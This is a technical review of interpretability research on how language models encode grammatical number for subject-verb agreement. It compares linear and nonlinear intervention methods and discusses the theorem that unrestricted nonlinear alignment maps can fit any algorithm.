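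One variant of HDMI does send gradients through the nonlinear layers, by taking into account words the model has yet to generate. Khorasani and colleagues asked for "were" instead of "was" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", and the model adjusted the subject in advance, producing "Today, we were upset". They give examples like this, including one where the subject was not adjusted, but no scores.

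### Nonlinear versions of DAS

The methods above all start from a probe or from the output scores. The comparison between alignment maps of the kind that DAS trains and nonlinear versions comes from tasks other than agreement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to locate a causal variable in a model's hidden states. Each entry had to include an invertible map, its inverse and a list of coordinates to swap, and was scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

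Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this part of the competition, with two extensions of DAS. The first, the nonlinear featurizer, adds an MLP to the step that mixes features:

$$\hat{x} = \tanh\big(W_d\, \text{GeLU}(W_u x)\big).$$

GeLU is a standard nonlinear function for MLP neurons, and tanh maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. The second extension, the orthogonal nonlinear projection, leaves out the MLP and keeps only the tanh.

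These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure is the average IIA over layers, in per cent, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer. A dash means there was no entry.

| Variable | Linear DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
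| Carrying the one in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |

The nonlinear versions gained 8 to 12 points on cities and 4 on the position of an answer, but nothing on carrying the one. On cities, the MLP did no better than the simpler tanh version. The MLP is more flexible, so it should have done better if the variables had a complicated nonlinear code.

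According to Arad and colleagues, the MLP is active only during training. If the final test uses only the trained rotation, the map is as linear as the one from ordinary DAS. The gain would then come from better training, as it seems to have for White and colleagues' nonlinear probe. A rotation may therefore be able to score higher than it does with ordinary DAS.

If the nonlinear step is part of the final map, the higher scores need a control. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that nonlinear alignment maps often reached an IIA above 0.8 on a logic task in networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Arad and colleagues cite this work and call for more controls to show that a map has isolated a variable the model uses, rather than learned the variable itself. They report no scores for untrained models.

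*From Directions to Regions* (2026) later tested another alternative to global directions on the same city and multiple-choice tasks. The method describes hidden states by their local geometry, learns this description without labels, and uses labels to select the parts that match a variable. It consistently did better than the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. It has not been compared with these methods on agreement.

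### A version in hyperbolic space

An unpublished nonlinear variant of DAS uses *SyntaxGym*'s sentences. *Roots for Verbs*, a talk given at Heidelberg University in the winter of 2025–26, replaced the usual coordinate swap with a movement in hyperbolic space. Volume in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so it is well suited to representing trees, including those linguists use to describe sentences. The method moves the base's state part of the way towards the source's along the shortest path between them.

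According to the abstract, these interventions had strong effects that depended mainly on the verb, although verbs had no special position in the hyperbolic geometry. The abstract concludes that control over language models can be robustly nonlinear and questions interpretability methods that assume linearity.

The abstract contains no scores, so we can't tell whether the method outperformed ordinary DAS, or by how much. The study measured effects on the words after the verb, while agreement concerns the form of the verb. The method also changed both the geometry and the size of the movement. A linear method can make a partial movement too, by adding only half of the difference along a direction. Without that comparison, any improvement could come from the smaller step rather than the geometry.

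### The scores side by side

In the table, the agreement scores are reliabilities and the shared-task scores are average IIAs. HDMI counts as linear because it adds a fixed vector for each pair of verb forms.

| Study | Model | Task | Linear score | Nonlinear score | Control used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canby and colleagues | BERT, layers 1–9 | Agreement, Wikipedia | Lower at every layer | Higher at every layer | Separate probes, nearby noun's number |
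| Canby and colleagues | BERT, layer 12 | Agreement, Wikipedia | AlterRep 0.83 | FGSM 0.55 | As above, plus the predicted verb |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Wikipedia | HDMI 0.87, AlterRep 0.77 | PGD 0.47, FGSM 0.42 | Separate probes, nearby noun's number |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Agreement, Wikipedia | HDMI 0.89, AlterRep 0.49 | FGSM 0.61, PGD 0.61 | Separate probes, nearby noun's number |
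| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Agreement, CausalGym prepositional phrases | HDMI 0.97, AlterRep 0.91 | FGSM 0.91, PGD 0.36 | Separate probes, type of preposition |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Agreement, CausalGym prepositional phrases | HDMI 0.97, AlterRep 0.51 | PGD 0.92, FGSM 0.66 | Separate probes, type of preposition |
| Arad and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Country of a city | DAS 58% | 70% | No untrained model |
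| Arad and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Carrying the one | DAS 54% | 53% | No untrained model |
| *Roots for Verbs* (unpublished) | Not named | SyntaxGym, words after the verb | None given | None given | None given |

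## Why linear methods fall short where they do

When a linear method fails to change the verb, the model may encode grammatical number nonlinearly, but at least six other explanations are possible. Most are easier to test, so it makes sense to check them first.

### The model cannot do the task

An experimenter can't find the subject's grammatical number in an agreement computation that the model doesn't perform. A high error rate on unaltered sentences is a sign of this problem, so experimenters can check for it by scoring the model before they intervene.

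This check is needed even when a model has a neat internal code for the relevant concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They then gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 right and GPT-2 got 8, while random guessing among the seven days would get about 7.

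This explanation could account for some of linear methods' low scores in the smallest Pythia models, such as Pythia-31m, but not for their failures in BERT, which chose the right verb in nearly all of Canby and colleagues' test sentences.

However, a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the variable it needs. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, they copied part of its hidden state into an addition problem. In 63 per cent of cases the model then produced the correct sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. Similarly, a model can make an agreement error if it has the subject's grammatical number but hasn't learned that "swims" is singular.

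### The wrong layer or token

Information about the subject's number starts at the subject and reaches the verb's position in later layers, so a search can look for it too early at the verb or too late at the subject. Lasri and colleagues measured how much number information a linear probe could extract at the position of BERT's masked verb. They found none at layer 0, because every masked verb starts from the same vector, and the amount rose over the first seven layers. A search at the verb's position in layer 0 would therefore fail however BERT encodes number.

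The best test is to replace the whole hidden state with the one from the source sentence. If the verb doesn't change, then no map of that state, linear or nonlinear, can isolate a number variable that the model uses there. A trained direction might still change the verb by pushing the state beyond its normal range. If replacing one token's state doesn't change the verb but replacing several together does, the model has spread number over those tokens.

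Another sign is that later layers can recover number information after it is erased. Lasri and colleagues erased number at one token, then trained probes at the masked verb in later layers. BERT's accuracy on verbs fell when the information stayed missing from those layers and held up when they had recovered it.

The right place to intervene can be quite narrow. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to swap the starting month at the last token. IIA was nearly 100 per cent just before the MLP in layer 18 and about 80 percentage points lower just after it.

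Of the seven explanations, this one has the strongest direct evidence in the case of agreement, because the success of Hao and Linzen's flip in BERT depended heavily on which tokens they changed and which they took the directions from.

### A direction fitted to the inputs

A probe is trained only to separate singular from plural states, so the direction it finds may not affect the verb. Lasri and colleagues use the term "spurious" for an encoding that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

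If a probe is accurate but its direction has no effect at a place where replacing the whole state works, the probe may have missed a usable direction. To test this, an experimenter can train a direction on the model's outputs at the same place, for example with DAS, and check whether it works on new words. For birth years, Emneby and colleagues found a trained direction that worked where the probe's did not. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, also used DAS when the directions of greatest variance had no effect on how Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers.

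Lasri and colleagues found direct evidence of this for agreement too. Their probe trained on nouns and verbs together was accurate, but it found directions that BERT hardly used at the masked verb, even though the last layers had a usable linear code there. However, the small gap between the probe and DAS on CausalGym's agreement tasks suggests that a well-fitted probe may lose little.

### Too few dimensions

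A variable can lie in a linear subspace larger than the one the experimenter swaps. The days of the week, represented as points on a circle, are an example. If Monday is at angle zero and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so swapping that coordinate can't turn one into the other. A swap that works for every pair of days needs both coordinates of the plane.

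Engels and colleagues tested the plane in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by moving the state to another day's position on the circle and replacing everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the whole state.

If too few dimensions are the problem, the effect should grow as the subspace gets larger and then level off. Feucht and colleagues tried up to eight dimensions for weekdays and months and got their best results with eight, so a larger subspace might have worked better. In BERT, the effect of Hao and Linzen's flip also grew as the number of directions rose from two to eight.

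That growth could have other causes. INLP's first direction may be slightly wrong, so that later directions make up for the error. A larger subspace can also carry more of the noun's identity along with its number. An experimenter therefore has to test the larger subspace on new nouns and check what else it changes.

Grammatical number has only two values, so one dimension could hold it. In Pythia-1b, swapping one direction in the output of the main agreement head worked about as well as swapping the whole output. Using too few dimensions could still explain why linear methods fail elsewhere, but the agreement studies don't show that number needs more than one.

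### One direction for several kinds of sentence

A model might encode number along one direction in some sentences and along another in others. Suppose that changing the subject to plural moves the hidden state by (2, 0) in sentences with a prepositional phrase and by (0, 2) in sentences with a relative clause. In an even mix, the difference in means is (1, 1). Swapping along that direction in a prepositional-phrase sentence moves the state by (1, 1), which is half of the required change plus an equally large change along a direction that doesn't encode number in those sentences. If the relative-clause displacement were (−2, 0) instead, the difference in means would be zero.

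To test this explanation, an experimenter can fit a direction to each kind of sentence and apply it to the others. If the explanation is right, each direction will work poorly on the other kinds but better on its own kind than a single direction fitted to all of them. Adding dimensions is not a good test, because a plane containing both directions would also solve the problem.

The clearest case in agreement concerns parts of speech, since Lasri and colleagues found separate number directions for nouns and verbs in BERT.

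There is less evidence that the direction varies between constructions. Arora and colleagues trained a separate direction for each construction, so their scores don't show whether it varies. Yao and colleagues' transfers between constructions in Pythia-1b suggest that sentences with prepositional phrases and sentences with relative clauses largely share an encoding, while sentences where the verb comes straight after the subject have a partly separate one.

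Context can also shift hidden states without changing the direction. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 times the radius of the circle. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius, because the preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together.

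A shared shift like this doesn't affect a swap between matched sentences, because subtracting one state from the other cancels it. But it can make a flip fail by moving the singular and plural states to the same side of zero.

### The wrong algorithm

The experimenter may also be looking for a variable that the model doesn't compute. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes transformers that learned to put past-tense sentences into the present. In their present-tense training examples, the subject was also the most recent noun, so either could have determined the verb's form. When the two differed, as in "My newt near the elephants ran", the models tended to make the verb agree with the most recent noun. ("Linearly" in the title refers to word order.) In such a model, a search for the subject's number would fail, although the most recent noun's number might lie along a line.

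To test whether a wrong hypothesis explains a linear method's failure, we can keep the method and change the hypothesis. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers calendar questions with ordinary addition, although its circular representations of weekdays and months suggest that it moves around the circle. Asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from such questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time.

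A hypothesis can also be right for only some inputs, in which case the overall IIA is middling. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to find out which inputs those are:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the variable gives the predicted answer in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked.
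4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The method was first tested on a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". A search for the final answer at an early location had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78 per cent. In one of the groups of inputs the method found, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. The location therefore seemed to hold C rather than the final answer.

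In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and had to say who filled a cup. The hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list held mainly for the first three statements and the last one. IIA was 90 per cent on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98 per cent on those selected by a classifier that used SAE features.

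A high IIA within a group can still be uninformative. Li and colleagues also looked for a representation of a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B and found an overall IIA of 14.3 per cent. The groups that reached about 98 per cent consisted mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so an intervention that did nothing would also score well. To avoid this problem in a test of agreement, each group would need both singular and plural subjects.

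Li and colleagues did not test grammar. If the linked pairs were those without an attractor, that would suggest the model's choice of verb depends partly on the nearest noun. However, the first step would remove every sentence in which the attractor caused an error, so those would be worth sorting separately.

Some direct evidence shows that simple hypotheses about agreement are incomplete. Attractors change the odds a model gives the correct verb even when it chooses that verb, so the subject's number is not the only influence on those odds. Yao and colleagues' 18-neuron circuit also explained much less of the behaviour when an adverb came before the verb.

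### A nonlinear code

If the other explanations fail, the model may encode number nonlinearly. Suppose, for example, that hidden states have two entries, $x$ and $y$. Plural subjects produce the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular subjects produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. No line separates the two classes either, but the product $xy$ is 1 for every plural state and −1 for every singular one.

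The map

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x, xy)$$

therefore puts number in the second coordinate. Since $x$ is never zero here, dividing the second coordinate by $x$ reverses the map. Take (1, 1) as the base and (−1, 1) as the source. The map turns them into (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the source's second coordinate into the base gives (1, −1), and reversing the map leaves it at (1, −1). The subject is now singular and $x$ hasn't changed.

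Swapping only the original first coordinate would also have made this base singular, but with (1, −1) as the source it would have changed nothing. This swap gives the right number for half of all combinations of base and source. Swapping both coordinates always works, but it also replaces $x$, which may encode something else. Counting the dimensions needed to change the verb is therefore not enough to identify a nonlinear code. The experimenter also has to show that no linear subspace can be swapped to change number without changing other properties, and that a nonlinear map can change number alone on new sentences without being flexible enough to create the distinction itself.

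The example also shows that this explanation is close to the one in which the direction depends on context. If $x$ marks the kind of sentence, grammatical number lies along $y$ when $x$ is 1 and along $-y$ when $x$ is −1. An experimenter who sorted the sentences by $x$ would find a linear code for number in each group.

The clearest documented example of a nonlinear code comes from recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks, simpler relatives of LSTMs, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, then tried to change individual tokens in the stored sequence. The table gives the percentage of successful interventions by hidden state size.

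| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one variable per token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, one variable per pair of neighbouring tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Based on magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

At a size of 256, the linear method mostly failed when the hypothesis used single tokens and succeeded when it used pairs, so the failures came from the hypothesis rather than from linearity. Both versions failed on the two smallest networks. Those networks could do the task, repeating at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, and the method could choose how many dimensions to give each variable. The method also worked on networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output as input.

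These small networks store a token in the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and mark its position by the size of the vector. The first token has the largest vector, and each later token has a smaller one. The network outputs the token with the largest vector, removes it, and repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

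A made-up example with two nouns, a subject and an attractor, shows why a linear method can't read the inner layers. Let plural be 1 and singular −1, and let the state be the subject's number plus a tenth of the attractor's. The four possible states are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign of the state always gives the subject's number. But the attractor is plural at 1.1 and −0.9 and singular at 0.9 and −1.1, so no single threshold can separate its plural states from its singular ones.

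Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, but did not test this. Their networks did not process grammar, nor did the models in the studies of weekdays, months and numerical comparison.

Work on concept manifolds, the curved surfaces or lines along which related states lie, deals more directly with grammar. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped the hidden states of several models into clusters without assuming that concepts are linear. A language model then labelled 45 per cent of the clusters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 53 per cent of those in Qwen3-8B as syntactic. The researchers used the clusters to compare layers and models, but that comparison does not show whether a linear map could separate the same states or whether the clusters affect the choice of verb.

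A curved arrangement may also play little part in the model's computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, numerals lie along a curve, yet Hindupur and colleagues could change which of two numbers the model picked as larger by swapping states along one direction. Gupta and colleagues found that even the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous ring. Moving the state halfway towards the next day shifted Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large changes off the ring shifted it by one to two hours.

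They also found that later layers reacted very little to small movements near a weekday's representation and much more strongly to movements between two days. If grammatical number works similarly, a short step along the right direction could leave the verb unchanged and look like a failure of linearity. Repeating the intervention with larger steps would show whether the step had just been too short.

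### The open case in BERT

The best candidate for a nonlinear code in agreement is at the masked verb in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, where nonlinear interventions did better than linear ones in Canby and colleagues' comparison. BERT can do the task, but it hardly seems to rely on number at that position before layer 9, so Canby and colleagues may have been looking in the wrong place. The Wikipedia sentences also included many constructions, so a single set of directions may have averaged over several codes.

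A purely nonlinear code, as in the invented four-state example, is unlikely in the later part of this range, because by the middle layers Lasri and colleagues' linear probe could extract nearly all the information about number at the hidden verb. BERT could still keep a second, nonlinear copy, or use number in a form that the probe didn't find. An experimenter could test this by replacing the whole state at the hidden verb in layer 4. If the verb changed, the experimenter could then train linear directions on BERT's outputs for each construction separately. A nonlinear map would be worth trying only if those directions failed.

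## Why an unrestricted nonlinear map can fit any model

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if an alignment map can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions some map aligns any network with any algorithm that solves the same task. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100 per cent, even if the network works nothing like the algorithm. If a nonlinear map trained at the hidden verb in layer 4 of BERT reversed verbs where every linear direction had failed, it would therefore be hard to tell whether BERT had a nonlinear code for grammatical number.

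### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers the kind of swap that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses, where the copied values come from a run on a real input. It has five assumptions:

1. One could list all possible inputs one after another, as with all finite strings of tokens. Mathematicians call such a set countable.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same hidden states.
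3. For each layer and each possible output, some hidden state makes the network give that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the right answer to every unaltered input.

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for agreement. The researchers prove that, with probability one, a transformer with random weights loses no information if it calculates without rounding. Their proof covers the states of all tokens in a layer taken together, and they only conjecture the same for a single token, such as "cabinets". A model with a large vocabulary might have some tokens it can never predict, but agreement needs only verb forms like "is" and "are". The fifth assumption is stricter, because attractors cause errors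 even in good models. An experimenter could meet it by using only sentences the model gets right.

### Two algorithms for four sentences

In a small example of the proof, the map turns each sentence's hidden state into a code with two entries, and either entry is enough to identify the sentence.

| Sentence | Code | Subject | Do the nouns match in number? | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | (1, 1) | Singular | Yes | is |
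| The key to the cabinets | (2, 2) | Singular | No | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | (3, 3) | Plural | No | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | (4, 4) | Plural | Yes | are |

The usual hypothesis is that the model stores the subject's number and picks the matching verb form. A less plausible "match algorithm" stores whether the two nouns match in number. If they match, it uses the verb form for the second noun, and otherwise it uses the opposite form. This algorithm also gives the right verb for all four sentences.

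We use the first entry of the code to hold the algorithm's variable. With "The key to the cabinets" as the base and "The key to the cabinet" as the source, copying the source's first entry into the base's code gives (1, 2). No sentence has this code, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for.

The subject-number algorithm predicts "is", because the source's subject is singular. So we assign (1, 2) to any unused hidden state from which the model predicts "is". The match algorithm predicts "are", because the nouns match in the source and the second noun is plural in the base. For that algorithm, we build a different map that assigns (1, 2) to an unused state from which the model predicts "are".

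We can treat all 12 mixed codes the same way. This gives one map with an IIA of 100 per cent for the subject-number algorithm and another with an IIA of 100 per cent for the match algorithm, even though the two algorithms disagree on 8 of the 12 swaps.

The full proof does this for an infinite list of inputs. It never runs out of unused states. The mixed codes are countable, but if one hidden state leads to "is", so do the uncountably many states in a small region around it. The proof then goes through the layers in order, using the spare neurons to keep track of earlier variables, and extends each map to be invertible everywhere.

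After a swap, the right answer comes from the way we built the map. All the network contributes is that some states lead to "is" and others to "are". A rotation doesn't have this freedom, because one matrix has to handle every sentence and can't place each mixed code separately. (With few sentences and many dimensions, even a linear map has some room to fit arbitrary outputs, as CausalGym's control tasks showed.)

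Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked under what conditions a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that early answers required only a suitable mapping from the system's states to the computation's. "Triviality arguments", that almost anything would then compute almost anything, convinced many philosophers that this was too weak. Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations between the system's parts to match those in the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but the theorem shows that the requirement is still too weak if any invertible function can define the parts.

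### Maps that researchers can train

Nobody could write down the proof's map for a real model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore also tests three kinds of map that are practical to use. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks which ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation that may include a reflection, as in ordinary DAS. The nonlinear map is a reversible network (RevNet). In the standard design, each layer splits the state into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes

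$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(y_1)$ from $y_2$ recovers $x_2$, and subtracting $F(x_2)$ from $y_1$ then recovers $x_1$. The map is therefore invertible however complicated $F$ and $G$ are, and it becomes more flexible with more layers or larger ones.

The main experiments use a hierarchical equality task. A network gets four short random vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and evaluates

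$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or neither is. The network has three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99 per cent accurate after training. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. IIA for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, as it had in the original DAS study, but was nearly perfect in every layer with RevNets. IIA therefore no longer appeared to show where the network holds the two results.

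RevNets also succeeded before training, when the network's weights were still random. The most flexible one reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

But the RevNets couldn't fit every algorithm. Another candidate algorithm copies the first vector and does all the comparing at the end. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, although if the theorem's assumptions hold, some map gives it perfect IIA. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 examples fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but one trained on 1.28 million never got above 55 per cent, even on its training data. The RevNet was probably too small to represent the map it needed.

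### Untrained language models

The researchers also tested Pythia models on indirect object identification, in which the model must name who receives something. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, then picks the other person. Copying this variable from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

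Of the four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet RevNets aligned all four models perfectly with the algorithm when their weights were random. In the two smallest models, the alignment was worse after training than before. The researchers suspect that these models' hidden states had become too similar for the RevNet to extract the information needed for the alignment.

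They followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but a RevNet with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

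The theorem assumes that the model solves the task, so it doesn't strictly apply to an untrained model. The four-sentence example suggests why this hardly matters for IIA. Even if a model predicted "is" after all four sentences, we could still make all 12 swaps produce the correct verb, as long as some hidden state led to "are".

A failed search is hard to interpret too. In one of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found no good RevNet although the model had learned the task. They attribute the failure to the map's training, which often made no progress for thousands of steps before suddenly succeeding.

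### Networks with a known algorithm

The strongest evidence against flexible maps comes from small networks whose algorithm researchers chose. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each state that two vectors are equal. One algorithm works out "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. Another works out B and "A or C", then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in their second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's intermediate results there.

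| Algorithm the network learned to use | Linear IIA, right algorithm | Linear IIA, wrong algorithm | RevNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| B, "A or C" | About 100% | About 65% | Perfect for both |

The researchers could therefore identify the right algorithm using linear maps, but couldn't tell the two algorithms apart using RevNets. The setup favoured linear maps, though, because the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own set of neurons. The result doesn't show that linear maps would work as well on a network that encodes variables nonlinearly.

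None of these experiments tested agreement. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later tested alignment maps on agreement, but the maps were linear. The theorem applies to agreement as much as to any other task, but it doesn't show how easily a RevNet of practical size would fit agreement in an untrained model.

### Testing on new words

The theorem proves only that a map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The researchers acknowledge this and call the proof's map a form of extreme overfitting. In the four-sentence example, adding "The author near the senators" would create eight more mixed codes, and the old map doesn't specify where to send them.

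They tested this on indirect object identification. The main experiment tested the maps on new sentences containing names from the maps' training data. When they used different names for training and testing, even complex maps could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the RevNet still worked perfectly and the linear map worked reasonably well. The earlier success in untrained models therefore probably depended on memorised names.

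This matters for agreement because a RevNet could do well on CausalGym by memorising "author" and "authors". Studdiford and Misra's stricter splits would be much better for testing a nonlinear map.

Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. But generalisation isn't enough, because a map can learn a rule that works on new inputs even if the network doesn't use that rule. The vectors in the equality task were random, so the test vectors were new, and RevNets still got over 80 per cent on an untrained network.

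The match algorithm shows how this could happen with agreement. Suppose the state at "cabinets" has two entries, $s$ for the subject's number and $a$ for the attractor's, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The model predicts "are" if $s$ is positive and "is" if it is negative, so it simply uses the subject's number. Now use the map

$$(s, a) \mapsto (sa, a).$$

The product $sa$ is 1 if the nouns match and −1 if they don't, and dividing by $a$ reverses the map. "The key to the cabinets" has the state (−1, 1), which the map leaves unchanged. "The key to the cabinet" has the state (−1, −1), which becomes (1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate of the mapped state for "cabinets" with the one for "cabinet" gives (1, 1), and reversing the map leaves it at (1, 1). The model then predicts "are", as the match algorithm requires.

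The same is true of every other pair. This map needs no list of sentences, so it would work on any new noun whose number the model encodes in the same way. It would have an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm that the model doesn't use.

A linear map can't do this. With "The key to the cabinet" as the starting prompt, $s$ is −1. Under the match algorithm, copying from either "The key to the cabinets" or "The keys to the cabinet" must produce "are", so each must raise $s$ by more than 1. The effect of a linear swap depends linearly on the difference between the two states. Copying from "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns change, therefore raises $s$ by the sum of those two amounts, which is more than 2. The model would predict "are", but the match algorithm requires "is".

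### Simpler maps and untrained controls

Another reply is to limit the map's complexity, or to report IIA at several levels of complexity. For example, an eight-layer RevNet fitted the 410-million-parameter model before that model had learned anything, while smaller RevNets fitted it only later in training. Training therefore seems to have made the variable easier to extract.

It is hard to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be, and the earlier dispute over how powerful a probe should be never settled the same question. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. The researchers are inclined to favour linear maps here because the scores of these maps stayed closer to the model's own performance, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps' IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy,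 which suggests that they too had partly learned the task.

A map can be simple and still misleading. The match map needs only one multiplication, as does the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x, xy)$, which recovers number in the earlier four-state example of a nonlinear code. A limit on complexity that allows this useful map therefore also allows the misleading match map.

Untrained models can serve as a control. If a nonlinear map does as well on random weights as on the trained model, its score is not evidence of what the model learned. This control would have exposed that problem immediately on indirect object identification. It works best when the test set contains new words. In that setting, the trained and untrained models gave very different results.

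However, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one could be misleading. In the two smallest Pythia models the result would be negative, although training is very unlikely to have made them worse at the task than random weights. The control would also not detect the problem with the match map. An untrained model has no common code for the number of new nouns, so the match map would fail there and succeed in the trained model, just as we would expect from a real finding.

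A better test for this problem is to train maps for rival algorithms on the same model, as the researchers did with "(A and B) or (B and C)". If nonlinear maps fit the match algorithm as well as the subject-number algorithm, high IIA for subject number is not evidence that the model uses subject number.

### Deciding in advance which maps to allow

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, offer a mathematical restriction on the map. They assume the coordinates are divided into blocks, each holding one variable. They prove that an invertible map preserves every algorithm built on those blocks if it changes coordinates only within blocks, even if it also moves coordinates to new positions. Any other invertible map breaks at least one such algorithm, though it may leave a particular one intact.

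Their example of a harmful map replaces the first of two binary variables with a value that records whether the two differ. Setting the original first variable to 0 then means copying the second coordinate into the first, rather than setting one coordinate to a fixed value. The match map does essentially the same thing with $s$ and $a$. If we knew that $s$ and $a$ were separate blocks, the result of Zaghw and colleagues would be a reason to reject the match map. But an experimenter searching for the subject's number doesn't yet know the blocks, so the restriction is more useful for checking a map against existing knowledge than for finding a variable.

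That knowledge could come from linguistics. The 2025 position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that linguistic theory can supply explicit, falsifiable constraints on alignment maps. Its case studies are about phonology (the sound patterns of language) and morphology (the structure of words).

Agreement would suit this approach. In grammatical theory, the verb takes its number from the subject regardless of whether the subject matches another noun, which would rule out the match algorithm from the start. Theory also suggests that the same number variable should control both "is"/"are" and "has"/"have", whatever comes between subject and verb. An experimenter could therefore require a map trained on one verb and one construction to work on the others.

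Allowing only variables from linguistic theory would rule out many maps, but a correct theory of English isn't necessarily a correct theory of a language model. Some transformers learned to match the verb to the most recent noun, which is not a rule of English grammar, and the restricted search couldn't discover that. The constraint on the algorithm rules out the match map, but requiring the map to transfer to other verbs does not, because it changes $s$, and any verb that depends on $s$ would change too.

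### What a higher score is worth

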